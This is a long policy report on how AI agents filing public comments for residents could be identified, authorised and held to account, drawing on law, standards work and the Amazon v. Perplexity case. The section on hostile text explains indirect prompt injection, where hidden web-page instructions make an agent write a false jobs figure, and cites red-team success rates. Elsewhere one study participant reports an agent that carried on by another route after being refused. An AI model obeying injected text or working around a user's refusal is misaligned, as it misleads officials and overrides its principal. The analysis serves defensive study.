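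Even a good registry usually describes a product, but a district investigating a suspicious comment needs to know which running copy of the product, or instance, sent it. The agent-ID token in South and colleagues' design could give each instance its own identifier. The operator would keep a record linking each identifier to a customer account, much as a licensing office links a number plate to a car's registered keeper. The district would not need to see the customer's name unless something went wrong.

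The identifier leads to a responsible party, who may not be the person named on the comment. If a campaign firm holds the account, the identifier leads to the firm, which is still useful because an investigator can then ask the firm for its evidence that residents agreed.

An operator can lose its records, invent them or refuse to share them. Someone who runs a free model on their own computer may be both operator and customer, with no company to ask for records. An identifier therefore needs a rule about who must keep the records and who may demand them.

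### Attestation of the software

None of these methods shows that the agent is running the software its operator claims. Attestation is meant to show this. A protected chip in the machine calculates a hash of the software's code and signs it with a key that the software cannot read. The website compares the hash with those of approved versions. If somebody has altered the agent, for example to remove the step where Lena approves the text, the hash no longer matches.

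Remote attestation shows that a particular program was running on a particular kind of machine, but not that the program behaved well. Hidden text on a web page can mislead an unmodified agent, and an approved program will accept instructions from anybody who is logged in.

Attestation is also politically risky, because sites that can demand proof of approved software can keep out browsers they dislike, including ones that block advertisements or change how a page looks. Educated Guesswork objects for this reason to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal for attestation on the open web that Google engineers made in 2023 and later dropped. A bank has a reasonable case for checking the software on its own employees' laptops, but a public body that checked citizens' laptops would be deciding which programs people may use to petition it.

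### Why a forged comment could pass every check

Suppose a campaign firm buys a list of residents that includes Lena and uses a respectable commercial agent to file comments in their names. The agent gives its true name, and the operator's signature is valid. The operator is in the registry, the instance identifier leads to a paying account, and attestation confirms that nobody has modified the software. The agent passes all these checks even though Lena doesn't know about the comment.

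Suppose Lena writes a small agent herself and tells it to file her comment. The agent has no registered operator, no recognized signature and no approved version of its code, so it fails every check, even though she agreed to every word of the comment.

None of these methods shows that Lena consented, because they only establish facts about the software and the company or person running it. To show consent, the district needs a record from her, such as the delegation token. It can then use agent identification to confirm that the agent presenting the token is the one she chose. With both, the district would also know whom to question if the comment were disputed, and what that party was supposed to have permission to do.

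### Labels on discussion platforms

Large discussion platforms have dealt with automated accounts for longer than most public agencies have. Twitter, now X, introduced a label for them in 2022. The person running an automated account connects it to their own account by logging in, and the automated account's profile then shows the label and a link to that person's account. The label is good evidence that one person controls both accounts, but its absence shows very little, because someone running a covert campaign has no reason to add it.

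Discord, a chat platform, has a separate type of account for bots. Developers create these accounts through a developer portal, and Discord displays a tag next to each bot's name from the start, which makes the tag harder to avoid. Its rules forbid people from automating ordinary accounts, and it has also required developers to verify their identity before a bot can join more than 100 communities. But an agent that uses Discord through somebody's browser looks like an ordinary user until its behavior reveals that it is automated.

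The air district could copy the separate entrance, with a form that accepts comments from agents together with their delegation tokens. Operators would have a reason to use it only if the district gave those comments the same consideration as any others. If the district sent them to a slower queue or a spam folder, agents would go back to the form for people.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government has started to examine how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercially available products, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible project. The paper invited comments until April 2 on how to identify agents, authenticate them, limit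 their powers and record what they do.

The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, the Model Context Protocol and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. SPIFFE's companion software, SPIRE, can verify what those programs are. Another candidate, SCIM, creates, updates and cancels accounts across several systems at once, which would help when a company retires an agent with access to 20 services.

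Booth and colleagues raise several questions that would interest a public body. They ask how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, how to trace its actions back to a human's permission in a way that nobody can later deny, and whether an agent's identifier should be fixed or last for only one task. A fixed identifier makes it easier to notice an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, while a temporary one reveals less about the agent's user.

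But the project concentrates on enterprises. Its suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development, where an organization can control both the agents and the systems they reach. The paper excludes "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, though later rounds could cover agents that belong to individuals or face the public. Lena's agent is external, and the district has no reason to trust its source. An employer that adopts NIST's eventual advice will already know who its employees are, but the district finds it hard to establish who people are.

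The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program entry for a conference talk on November 10. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was due to explain how the responses had shaped the center's project, which the entry still describes as "planned". The center intends to produce a practice guide with a worked example. The guide could influence what agencies buy, but it would not oblige any of them to accept an agent's filing.

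### Amazon v. Perplexity

Whether a website may refuse an agent that a user has authorized is partly a legal question. The leading US case concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves and to stay off its site when it tells them to.

Amazon says the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon claims that it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes that before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a User-Agent that would have let Amazon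 recognize and block the Assistant.

In a letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued on November 4 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. A company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission or beyond the permission it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

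On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had refused Perplexity permission, even though its customers had given theirs. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

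On August 4, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, ruling that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court reasoned that to access a computer means to enter it, and that the law applies to "whoever" does so, meaning a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

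This let the judges distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook and the court assumed access without discussing it. They also applied the rule of lenity, which requires courts to read an unclear criminal law in favor of the accused. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for asking an agent to shop. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, welcomed the decision as a sensible technical reading of a law that large companies often use against smaller ones.

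### Whether the location of the computer should matter

The ruling protects agents that work in the user's browser but may not protect agents that do the same job from the operator's servers. If Lena's agent filed her comment from her laptop, she would probably be the one accessing the district's site. If it followed the same instructions and filed the same comment from a data center, a court could find that the operator had accessed the site.

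Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the store, because the Assistant stops working if its connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork replies that the Assistant needs this connection because of a business decision. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer so that the Assistant worked without the connection, but Amazon would probably object just as much.

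The same post also gives a reason to doubt the court's test. An operator can send the user's browser instructions unrelated to what the user asked for. The resulting requests would still come from her computer, with her cookies, but she would not be directing them. This matters more for public processes than for shopping. If a court concluded that "the user" accessed the district's website, that would not establish that Lena wanted a comment filed.

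Wu proposes asking whether the agent was acting for the user or for its operator. An operator whose agent follows the user's directions would normally share the user's permission to enter the website, wherever the agent runs, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes. This test seems better in principle because it depends on what the user wanted. It is harder to apply because, as Wu acknowledges, the website never sees the user's instruction. Wu expects websites to examine the requests they receive and obtain the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit. A delegation token could supply some of this evidence much earlier, at least when the user's instruction fits the token's fields.

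### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents' access to Amazon is narrow. The judges said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also assessed only who would probably win, based on the evidence so far, and did not issue a final judgment.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorization or whether Amazon had proved the required losses. The court also did not decide whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself would be accessing the website. The result might therefore be different if the agent were more autonomous or if the company's servers contacted the website's servers directly.

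The biggest gap concerns terms of service, since a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its contract with customers. An earlier case suggests that such terms could matter a great deal. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

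Contract terms may shift the risk to users, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers and finds no easy answer. Websites need a way to repel hostile software, but if every site can set its own conditions by contract, people may break rules they have never read. Wu observes that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, but that nothing in the record suggests it has done this to anyone using the Assistant.

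### After the August ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the ruling in place, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

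Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on September 21, that accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation is unproven but could be important because the August ruling depended heavily on the evidence about how Comet works. No further ruling appears to have followed.

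Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before it filed the complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see people's passwords, which go into secure storage. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

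The August ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit Comet or any other agent. A US website can still try to detect agents and turn them away, and it can ban them in its terms. It is less likely to succeed with a CFAA claim against an operator whose agent works through the user's browser, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

Amazon's complaint against Muse also shows why identifying agents is hard to separate from the power to refuse them. Amazon's spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. An operator that accepts both conditions enables the business to block its agent. Perplexity faced the same choice when it declined to identify the Assistant.

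A public body that wants agents to identify themselves would have to offer them a better outcome than being blocked. It also has less freedom than a shop to turn people away. If Amazon blocks a shopper's agent, the shopper can buy the same shoes elsewhere, but Lena's district has only one air regulator, and a claimant cannot take her disability claim to a competing benefit office. A later section covers when an agency may refuse a submission because an agent filed it.

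## What a valid authorization does not show

Lena's comment might not express her opinion even if it reaches the air district from an identified agent, with a valid token and a personhood credential that nobody else has used on the docket. She might have rented out her credential, or clicked "approve" without reading. The words might have come from a campaign, the agent's operator or a web page the agent visited. In each of these cases a real person authorized the filing, so no name was forged.

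### Credentials for sale or rent

The best evidence about lending credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that was meant to give each verified person one vote and an equal share of its rewards. To stay verified, everyone had to log in at the same time every one to three weeks and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that this kept bots out until at least May 2022. By then, however, 23 entities controlled about 40% of the accounts.

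Most of them were what the paper calls "puppeteers". They recruited real people to solve the puzzles, sometimes paid them, and used their secret keys to run the accounts. An account earned only $2 to $14 per round, so the puppeteers presumably paid each recruit less than that. Two of the paper's three authors hold Idena's tokens and one of them founded it, which makes this unflattering result more believable.

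Idena had a defense against the outright sale of accounts. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the key could withdraw the locked money and cancel the account, so a buyer had little reason to trust a seller who might have kept a copy of the key. But a puppeteer could still rent an account, because the same person came back for every puzzle session and the puppeteer used the account in between. Regular re-checks of personhood credentials would have the same weakness.

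Weaker credentials are much cheaper. Many websites check new users by texting a code to their phone, and throwaway numbers for this typically cost less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). World's iris-based credential cost more. In 2023, people in China were buying scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. The company replied that the main problem was the sale of verified World IDs through third-party apps. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that a crypto investigator has since renewed the accusation. None of these reports establishes how many World IDs people have sold.

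The broadband campaign against net neutrality paid about 49 cents per fake comment. At these prices, a phone check would have added roughly 60% to its costs, while an iris credential would have multiplied them by about 60. These figures probably overstate the protection, because a campaign needs each credential for only one docket and could rent it rather than buy it.

Delegation tokens may make it easier for people to rent out their credentials. Someone who lends her secret key risks everything it gives access to, but a token can let a campaign's agent file one comment and do nothing else. This limit protects Lena from her own agent, but it also makes selling her signature less risky for her.

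One remedy is to check that the enrolled person is present when she authorizes an agent. Biometric Update reports that World demonstrated a selfie check for this in April 2026. It should stop a buyer who has only the key, but not a seller willing to take the selfie. An agency could also look for thousands of people delegating to the same agent on identical terms, though a union's unpaid campaign would look much the same. Agencies can probably make paid consent more expensive and require campaigns to declare it, but they can't expect to detect all of it.

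### Approval by reflex

Someone with dozens of agents might face thousands of permission requests, and South warns that people in this position begin to approve them by reflex, a problem known as consent fatigue. Most measurements so far are of programmers, whose coding agents ask before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to run commands. Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

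The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but low stakes alone would not easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the results while announcing an automatic check that replaces most of these requests.

Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of requests, and only three read them carefully. Refusing requests can also be frustrating. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several, but the agent carried on by another route.

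A public comment differs greatly from a computer command, though. Lena would see one request, in ordinary language, about a foundry near her home. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so people do seem to push back when asked about something larger and easier to understand. But Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that freelancers sent most of their AI-written cover letters with little or no editing, even though they were competing for paid work. Some may have read the letters and liked them.

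Approval of the final text is still much better evidence than standing permission, but the design of the approval page matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate, so the district's page should not look like a cookie notice. Offering narrower permissions alongside yes and no may also help. When participants in *Options, Not Clicks* had such options, the share of decisions that granted a limited permission rose from 13.3% to 46.3%.

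The authorization server could also record how long the page was open. If Lena approved 900 words in two seconds, she can't have read them on that page. She may have read them earlier in her agent's own window, so the server should ask her again rather than reject the comment.

### Real consent to somebody else's letter

Now take a campaign that does everything openly with its supporters. An environmental group asks 5,000 residents whether it may write to the air district for them, and all of them agree. Its model then produces 5,000 different letters. This resembles older kinds of campaign in most ways:

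| | Petition | Form-letter drive | Consented AI campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the words** | The organizers | The organizers, though senders may edit | A model, following the organizers' instructions |
| **What the supporter does** | Signs | Clicks "send" | Approves a letter or gives general permission |
| **What the official receives** | One text with many names | Many copies of one text | Many different texts |
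| **Is the common origin visible?** | Yes | Usually, with software that groups copies | Often not |

The case for equal treatment starts from the fact that nobody expects the signers of a petition to have written it. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders add that the rich have always been able to hire writers, and they welcome AI that gives everyone else the same help. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies already cope with large volumes of letters by giving priority to sophisticated parties whose objections threaten a lawsuit. An agent that helps a resident write more like those parties reduces their advantage over her.

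Schneier and Sanders object to lobbyists who use AI to write many letters and pass them off as individual opinions. Consent does not fully answer this objection. If 5,000 people separately report a smell of burning plastic at night, the district has strong evidence about the foundry. If a model puts the smell into 5,000 letters because the organizers mentioned it, the district has one unverified claim with 5,000 supporters, but the letters look like separate reports.

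Officials can't be expected to tell machine-written letters from human-written ones by reading them. In an experiment with GPT-3, an early language model, US state legislators replied to 17.3% of human-written letters and 15.4% of machine-written ones, according to Causes. Brookings describes one machine-written email that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", but current models rarely make such obvious mistakes.

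The argument for equal treatment therefore holds for counting people but not for counting texts. The group's 5,000 supporters deserve the same weight as 5,000 signatures on a petition, and each distinct argument in their letters deserves one reply. The group could do this most simply by filing one text with 5,000 authorizations attached, plus a separate statement from anyone who has something to add. ModernAction, which helps people write to Congress, already has an optional box for such details and gives the example of a daughter's school closing because of wildfire smoke. An honest campaign would lose little by filing this way, unlike one that depended on its letters looking unrelated.

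An agent with general permission can apply even a real opinion too broadly. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically submits it against every project under review. The objector is real and may well be sincere, but a planning officer who receives the objection learns only that this person dislikes housing projects in general, and nothing about the specific project.

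### Whether effort shows how much people care

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement has always required some effort, and that this effort showed officials that people cared. If AI writes the comments and reduces that effort to zero, he asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

Economists call this a costly signal, and it works when sending it is worthwhile only for people who have the quality in question. Two studies of the labor website Freelancer.com show what can happen when the signal no longer takes effort to send. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models became common, employers valued an application tailored to the job one standard deviation more closely than average about as much as a $26 lower bid. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether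 the worker would complete the job. Both relationships weakened sharply or disappeared afterwards. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui and colleagues found that after the site introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. Workers who still wrote their own letters also gained less from tailoring them. They found no change in how many people employers hired overall. Residents who write their own comments may already be facing a similar problem, as officials come to assume that a machine wrote everything.

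Tailored applications were informative because good workers found them easier to produce, but people who care more about air pollution don't necessarily find it easier to write to a regulator. Suppose Lena, who writes more comfortably in Spanish, needs four hours to write a letter in English and cares enough to spend three. A retired lawyer needs 20 minutes and would spend up to an hour. Only the lawyer writes, although Lena would spend three times as long. If an agent reduces the work to five minutes, both of them write, but so does a man who would have spent only six minutes. The district then learns more about who has an opinion but less about how strongly they hold it.

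Requiring that effort again would bring back this distortion. Schmitz and colleagues note that obstacles such as fees and in-person appointments most deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. The signal was also already weak before AI, since sending a form letter took a couple of clicks. Cabaldon is right that officials have lost something, but the loss is much smaller in federal rulemaking, where the number of comments has no formal weight, than on an elected board that judges public feeling by the messages it receives.

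Officials will probably look for other signals, as employers on Freelancer.com did when they relied more on workers' reputation scores. Cui and colleagues think that shift may favor established workers over newcomers. An air board that stopped trusting letters might likewise listen more to organizations it already knows. A random survey of residents asking how strongly they feel would be fairer, and it would directly measure what the effort of writing a letter was supposed to show.

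### Shadow principals and hidden sponsors

Even if Lena chooses her own agent and tells it what to write, she is not the only one who influences it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses this term for the developers that design, build and market agents. Their influence over an agent is, in Lee's words, "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", even while the agent supposedly acts for its user. Lee argues that agency law, which deals with people who act for others and not with government agencies, has no adequate tools for such a party. (The duty of loyalty that a human representative owes is a matter for the next section.)

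*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) also applies the term to advertisers and platforms. These parties might influence an agent through its training data or by controlling which information reaches it, and the user may never find out. Lena's agent could leave out the strongest study on foundry smoke because its search supplier ranks an industry website first. She has never heard of the study, so she would approve the comment in good faith without noticing the omission.

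Some of this influence is benign. For example, a developer overrides the user when it trains its agent to refuse to write threats. Both papers explain how steering could happen, but neither documents a case in which an operator slanted citizens' comments. An agent could also slant comments without anyone intending it. In the DOCKET study described earlier, the models' feedback on proposed rules was least similar to that of labor unions.

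An agent that edits Lena's letter might also change her mind. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. In it, messages about public policies moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points, according to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). If an agent has persuaded Lena like this, she will read the final text and sincerely agree with it. Outside testers could look for this steering on a copy of the district's website. They would have the same agent act for hundreds of invented principals with opposing views and check whether it argues one side less well.

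A hidden sponsor is a simpler problem because it involves a payment. The South Coast air district told Planning Magazine that comments can be "difficult to verify" when someone has paid a firm to generate and submit them in bulk. A sponsor field in the delegation token would help, particularly if Lena also saw it before she approved, since she might not want to sign a letter about clean air that a furnace manufacturer had paid for.

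Such a rule would have to cover more than the first payer. In the North Carolina pipeline campaign, a rule that covered only CiviClick's direct customer would have revealed an intermediary, not Williams. Money given to an association for general purposes is even harder to cover. For example, no outsider has established what Chevron's payment to the Bay Area Council was for. Sponsors can also lie, but a false declaration would at least give an investigator a specific claim to disprove.

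Disclosing whether a person or an AI wrote the text is less useful. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that AI had written a message and others that a human expert had. Most people believed the label, but it made no difference to how persuasive they found the message. The experiment did not include officials or test labels about sponsors. Officials would probably benefit more from knowing that a letter is one of 5,000 from the same campaign, because they could then group the letters.

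### Hostile text on a web page

The hidden text described earlier, which was meant to widen an agent's permissions, could also change what the agent writes. For example, a page about the foundry might contain an instruction for AI systems to write that the smoke limits would eliminate 400 jobs. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the page's contents as one stream of text and may mistake one for the other.

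The checks on Lena's token limit where the agent can file, but they don't stop hidden text from changing the draft before she sees it. Once she approves the draft, the text fingerprint covers the false jobs figure too.

Defenses have improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% with full access and no such check. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so they were new to all the models tested.

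These results may not carry over to public comments. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. One slanted sentence in a letter would not count, and an automatic check is less likely to block it because the user asked for a letter. Lena would have a better chance of catching the false figure if the agent listed the source of every factual claim next to the draft, since a figure of 400 jobs from the foundry's website would look odd in a letter supporting the limits.

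### Asking the principal directly

The district could also send Lena a copy of the comment and ask her to report any problem. It should use an address from her verified account, not one that came with the submission. If she commented under a docket code, her wallet app would have to forward the message, because the district would not know who she was.

If an agency counted only the comments that people confirmed, and people replied as rarely as in the South Coast inquiry (about 3%), 20,000 genuine letters would shrink to about 580. People would presumably respond more often to a message that arrived minutes after they had filed, but many would still ignore it. It would be safer to let people disown a comment and to draw no conclusion from silence. But a benefit office that receives a request to redirect a claimant's payments should wait for the claimant to confirm it, since a mistake could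 leave them without money for rent.

An agent with access to Lena's email could answer the message for her. Sending the request to an app on her phone that the agent can't control, as in the method South recommends, would prevent this. A face check would make it harder still. Both add work for Lena and could shut out people without a suitable phone.

Direct confirmation is good at catching a filing the principal never knew about, or one that differs from what she remembers approving. It does little about paid consent, because someone who has rented out her credential has good reason to confirm. It also doesn't help much if the principal both approved and confirmed the letter without reading it. The district could ask which side her comment took, which would catch some people in both groups but also wrongly flag a few who had read the letter carefully and misunderstood the question.

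## Power of attorney and other legal models of representation

Lena's token shows the air district what she permitted, but not whether the law will treat the agent's filing as hers. A power of attorney, long established in law, is a signed record in which a principal authorizes somebody else (called the holder here) to act in her place. The holder does not have to be a lawyer.

Power of attorney rules differ between countries and US states. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from a conference of lawyers appointed by state governments, is a good guide to the US rules because most states have adopted a version of it. It mainly covers money and property and excludes health-care decisions, but it lets a holder file documents with government bodies and talk to officials about any subject the power covers.

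### What a token can copy from a power of attorney

Anyone capable of making a decision can generally authorize somebody else to make it. She must sign the power of attorney or direct somebody to sign it for her in her presence. A notary is optional, but courts presume that a notarized signature is genuine. A delegation token could meet the requirement for a signed document, since the model law accepts electronic records and signatures. But a notary who meets Lena may notice that she is confused or that her nephew is answering for her, while an authorization server only records that somebody logged in to her account and clicked.

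A power of attorney can be general, covering nearly everything the principal could do, or limited to one task, such as selling a house. Even a general power does not let the holder make gifts, change who receives the principal's pension after her death or pass the authority to somebody else, unless the document expressly allows it. Limits are easier to enforce with a token than on paper, because software can check every filing against the token's limits. An agency could also apply the rule about express permission to tokens, for example by not letting an agent withdraw a claim or redirect a payment unless the token specifically allows it.

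People often sign a power of attorney because they expect to need help later. The model law therefore makes it "durable" by default, so it continues after the principal loses the capacity to manage her affairs. It also does not expire with age unless the document sets an end date. Tokens do not reproduce this durability well. Short lifetimes protect Lena from a stolen or forgotten token, but she has to keep renewing her permission, which she might not be able to do after a stroke. A token that lasted for years would keep working, but possibly with nobody supervising the agent. Someone who wants help with her benefits to continue after she loses capacity should probably give a durable power to a relative, who could then use the software and check its work.

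Some powers of attorney take effect only when the principal loses capacity. If she has not chosen anyone to decide whether she has, a doctor can usually do so. A token could include the same condition, but the server would need a signed statement from the doctor before it activated the agent's permission.

A principal can revoke her power of attorney while she has capacity, and it ends when she dies. Someone who doesn't know it has ended can still rely on it. If Lena revokes the power at noon and a bank honors it in good faith at two o'clock, the transaction binds her. An agency that checks only a token's signature and expiry date could likewise accept a revoked token in good faith. The rule makes sense for paper because a bank clerk usually has no register to consult. An agency that can check for revocation in a second has much less excuse for not knowing, so a law about tokens should probably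 protect only agencies that check.

Third parties often hesitate to accept powers of attorney. In a 2002 survey for the model law's drafters, 63% of respondents, mostly lawyers, reported occasional difficulty getting one accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. In response, the model law protects anyone who accepts a notarized power in good faith, a rule that the West Virginia Legislature's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney* copies almost word for word. The model law also allows a court to order acceptance and award legal fees against anyone who refuses without a permitted reason. A token's signature is easier to check than a notary's stamp, but only a statute or the agency's own rules can oblige an agency to accept the token.

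The holder of a power of attorney takes on duties by starting to act. He must act in good faith, stay within his authority and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, or otherwise her best interests. The power of attorney cannot waive these duties. Unless it provides otherwise, he must also be loyal and careful and keep records. He must compensate for any loss he causes by breaking the rules. Kolt (2026) explains that instructions alone are not enough, because a principal who tries to control everything loses the benefit of delegating. A token can keep an AI agent within its scope and help with the records, but it cannot ensure good faith or provide somebody to sue.

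### Why software is not an agent in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent, who both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Software cannot agree to this, and it owns nothing that a court could take for a breach of duty. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

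The model law on powers of attorney presents the same obstacle. It defines the holder as a person, and its list of persons includes companies but not programs. Lena's token gives authority to Agent 7731, so it would fail as a power of attorney even with a perfect signature. A token that gave authority to the company running Agent 7731 might pass this test. But the model law also excludes powers granted on a government's own form for a governmental purpose. Lena gave her permission on the district's approval page, so the effect of her token would probably depend on the district's rules instead.

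Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law relies on the threat of lost pay, damages and sometimes prosecution to deter misconduct by agents, and that these threats do not deter software. They recommend using agency law as a list of problems for designers to solve, without applying its rules directly to programs.

The comparison with human agents is still useful because neither they nor agents based on language models execute commands perfectly. In a comment that Kolt quotes, the Restatement explains that a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

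### A comment that Lena never approved

Suppose Lena gives her agent standing permission to comment on foundry dockets during 2027 and tells it to support strict smoke limits. In March the agent files a comment in her name that accepts a two-year delay. She did not see the comment before it was filed and would not have approved it.

An agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that she wants it to do so. A human assistant would not have actual authority here, because someone told to support strict limits could not reasonably think that Lena wanted a delay.

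Instructions rarely cover everything, so actual authority includes what they imply. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. If Lena had told her agent to get the best deal it could, accepting a delay might also have been within its authority, even if she hated the result. The test is harder to apply to software, because it is unclear whether software has beliefs. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood from Lena's instructions, but it would need a reliable record of them.

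Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that somebody may act for the principal, if that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Lena approved the standing permission on the district's page, and the comment was on a docket that permission covered. The district could not have known about her private instruction to support strict limits, so it could reasonably treat the comment as hers, at least until she objected. If she had approved an exact text and the comment's fingerprint did not match it, the district's belief would not be reasonable.

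An agent can't create this authority by claiming it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may make agreements for new products on the bar's behalf. Her word alone would not be enough, but the bar made her its manager, and distributors reasonably expect managers to place orders. Likewise, an AI agent doesn't prove its authority by writing "I represent Lena Ortiz." If a campaign firm forged her permission, the comment would not bind her, even if the token looked convincing, because she did nothing to cause the district's mistake.

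The model law is more generous to third parties, protecting those who accept a forged but notarized power of attorney. Applying the same rule to tokens would put the risk of forgery on people like the three in the South Coast inquiry who knew nothing about their letters.

A person can also become responsible through carelessness. If she learns that others wrongly believe someone is acting for her and does not take reasonable steps to correct them, she may be liable to anyone who justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss. A benefit office that sent money to the wrong account might use this rule against a claimant who had ignored its warnings. The rule would be of little use to an air district that had only read a comment, because the district would have lost almost nothing.

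### Tool, operator or new legal status

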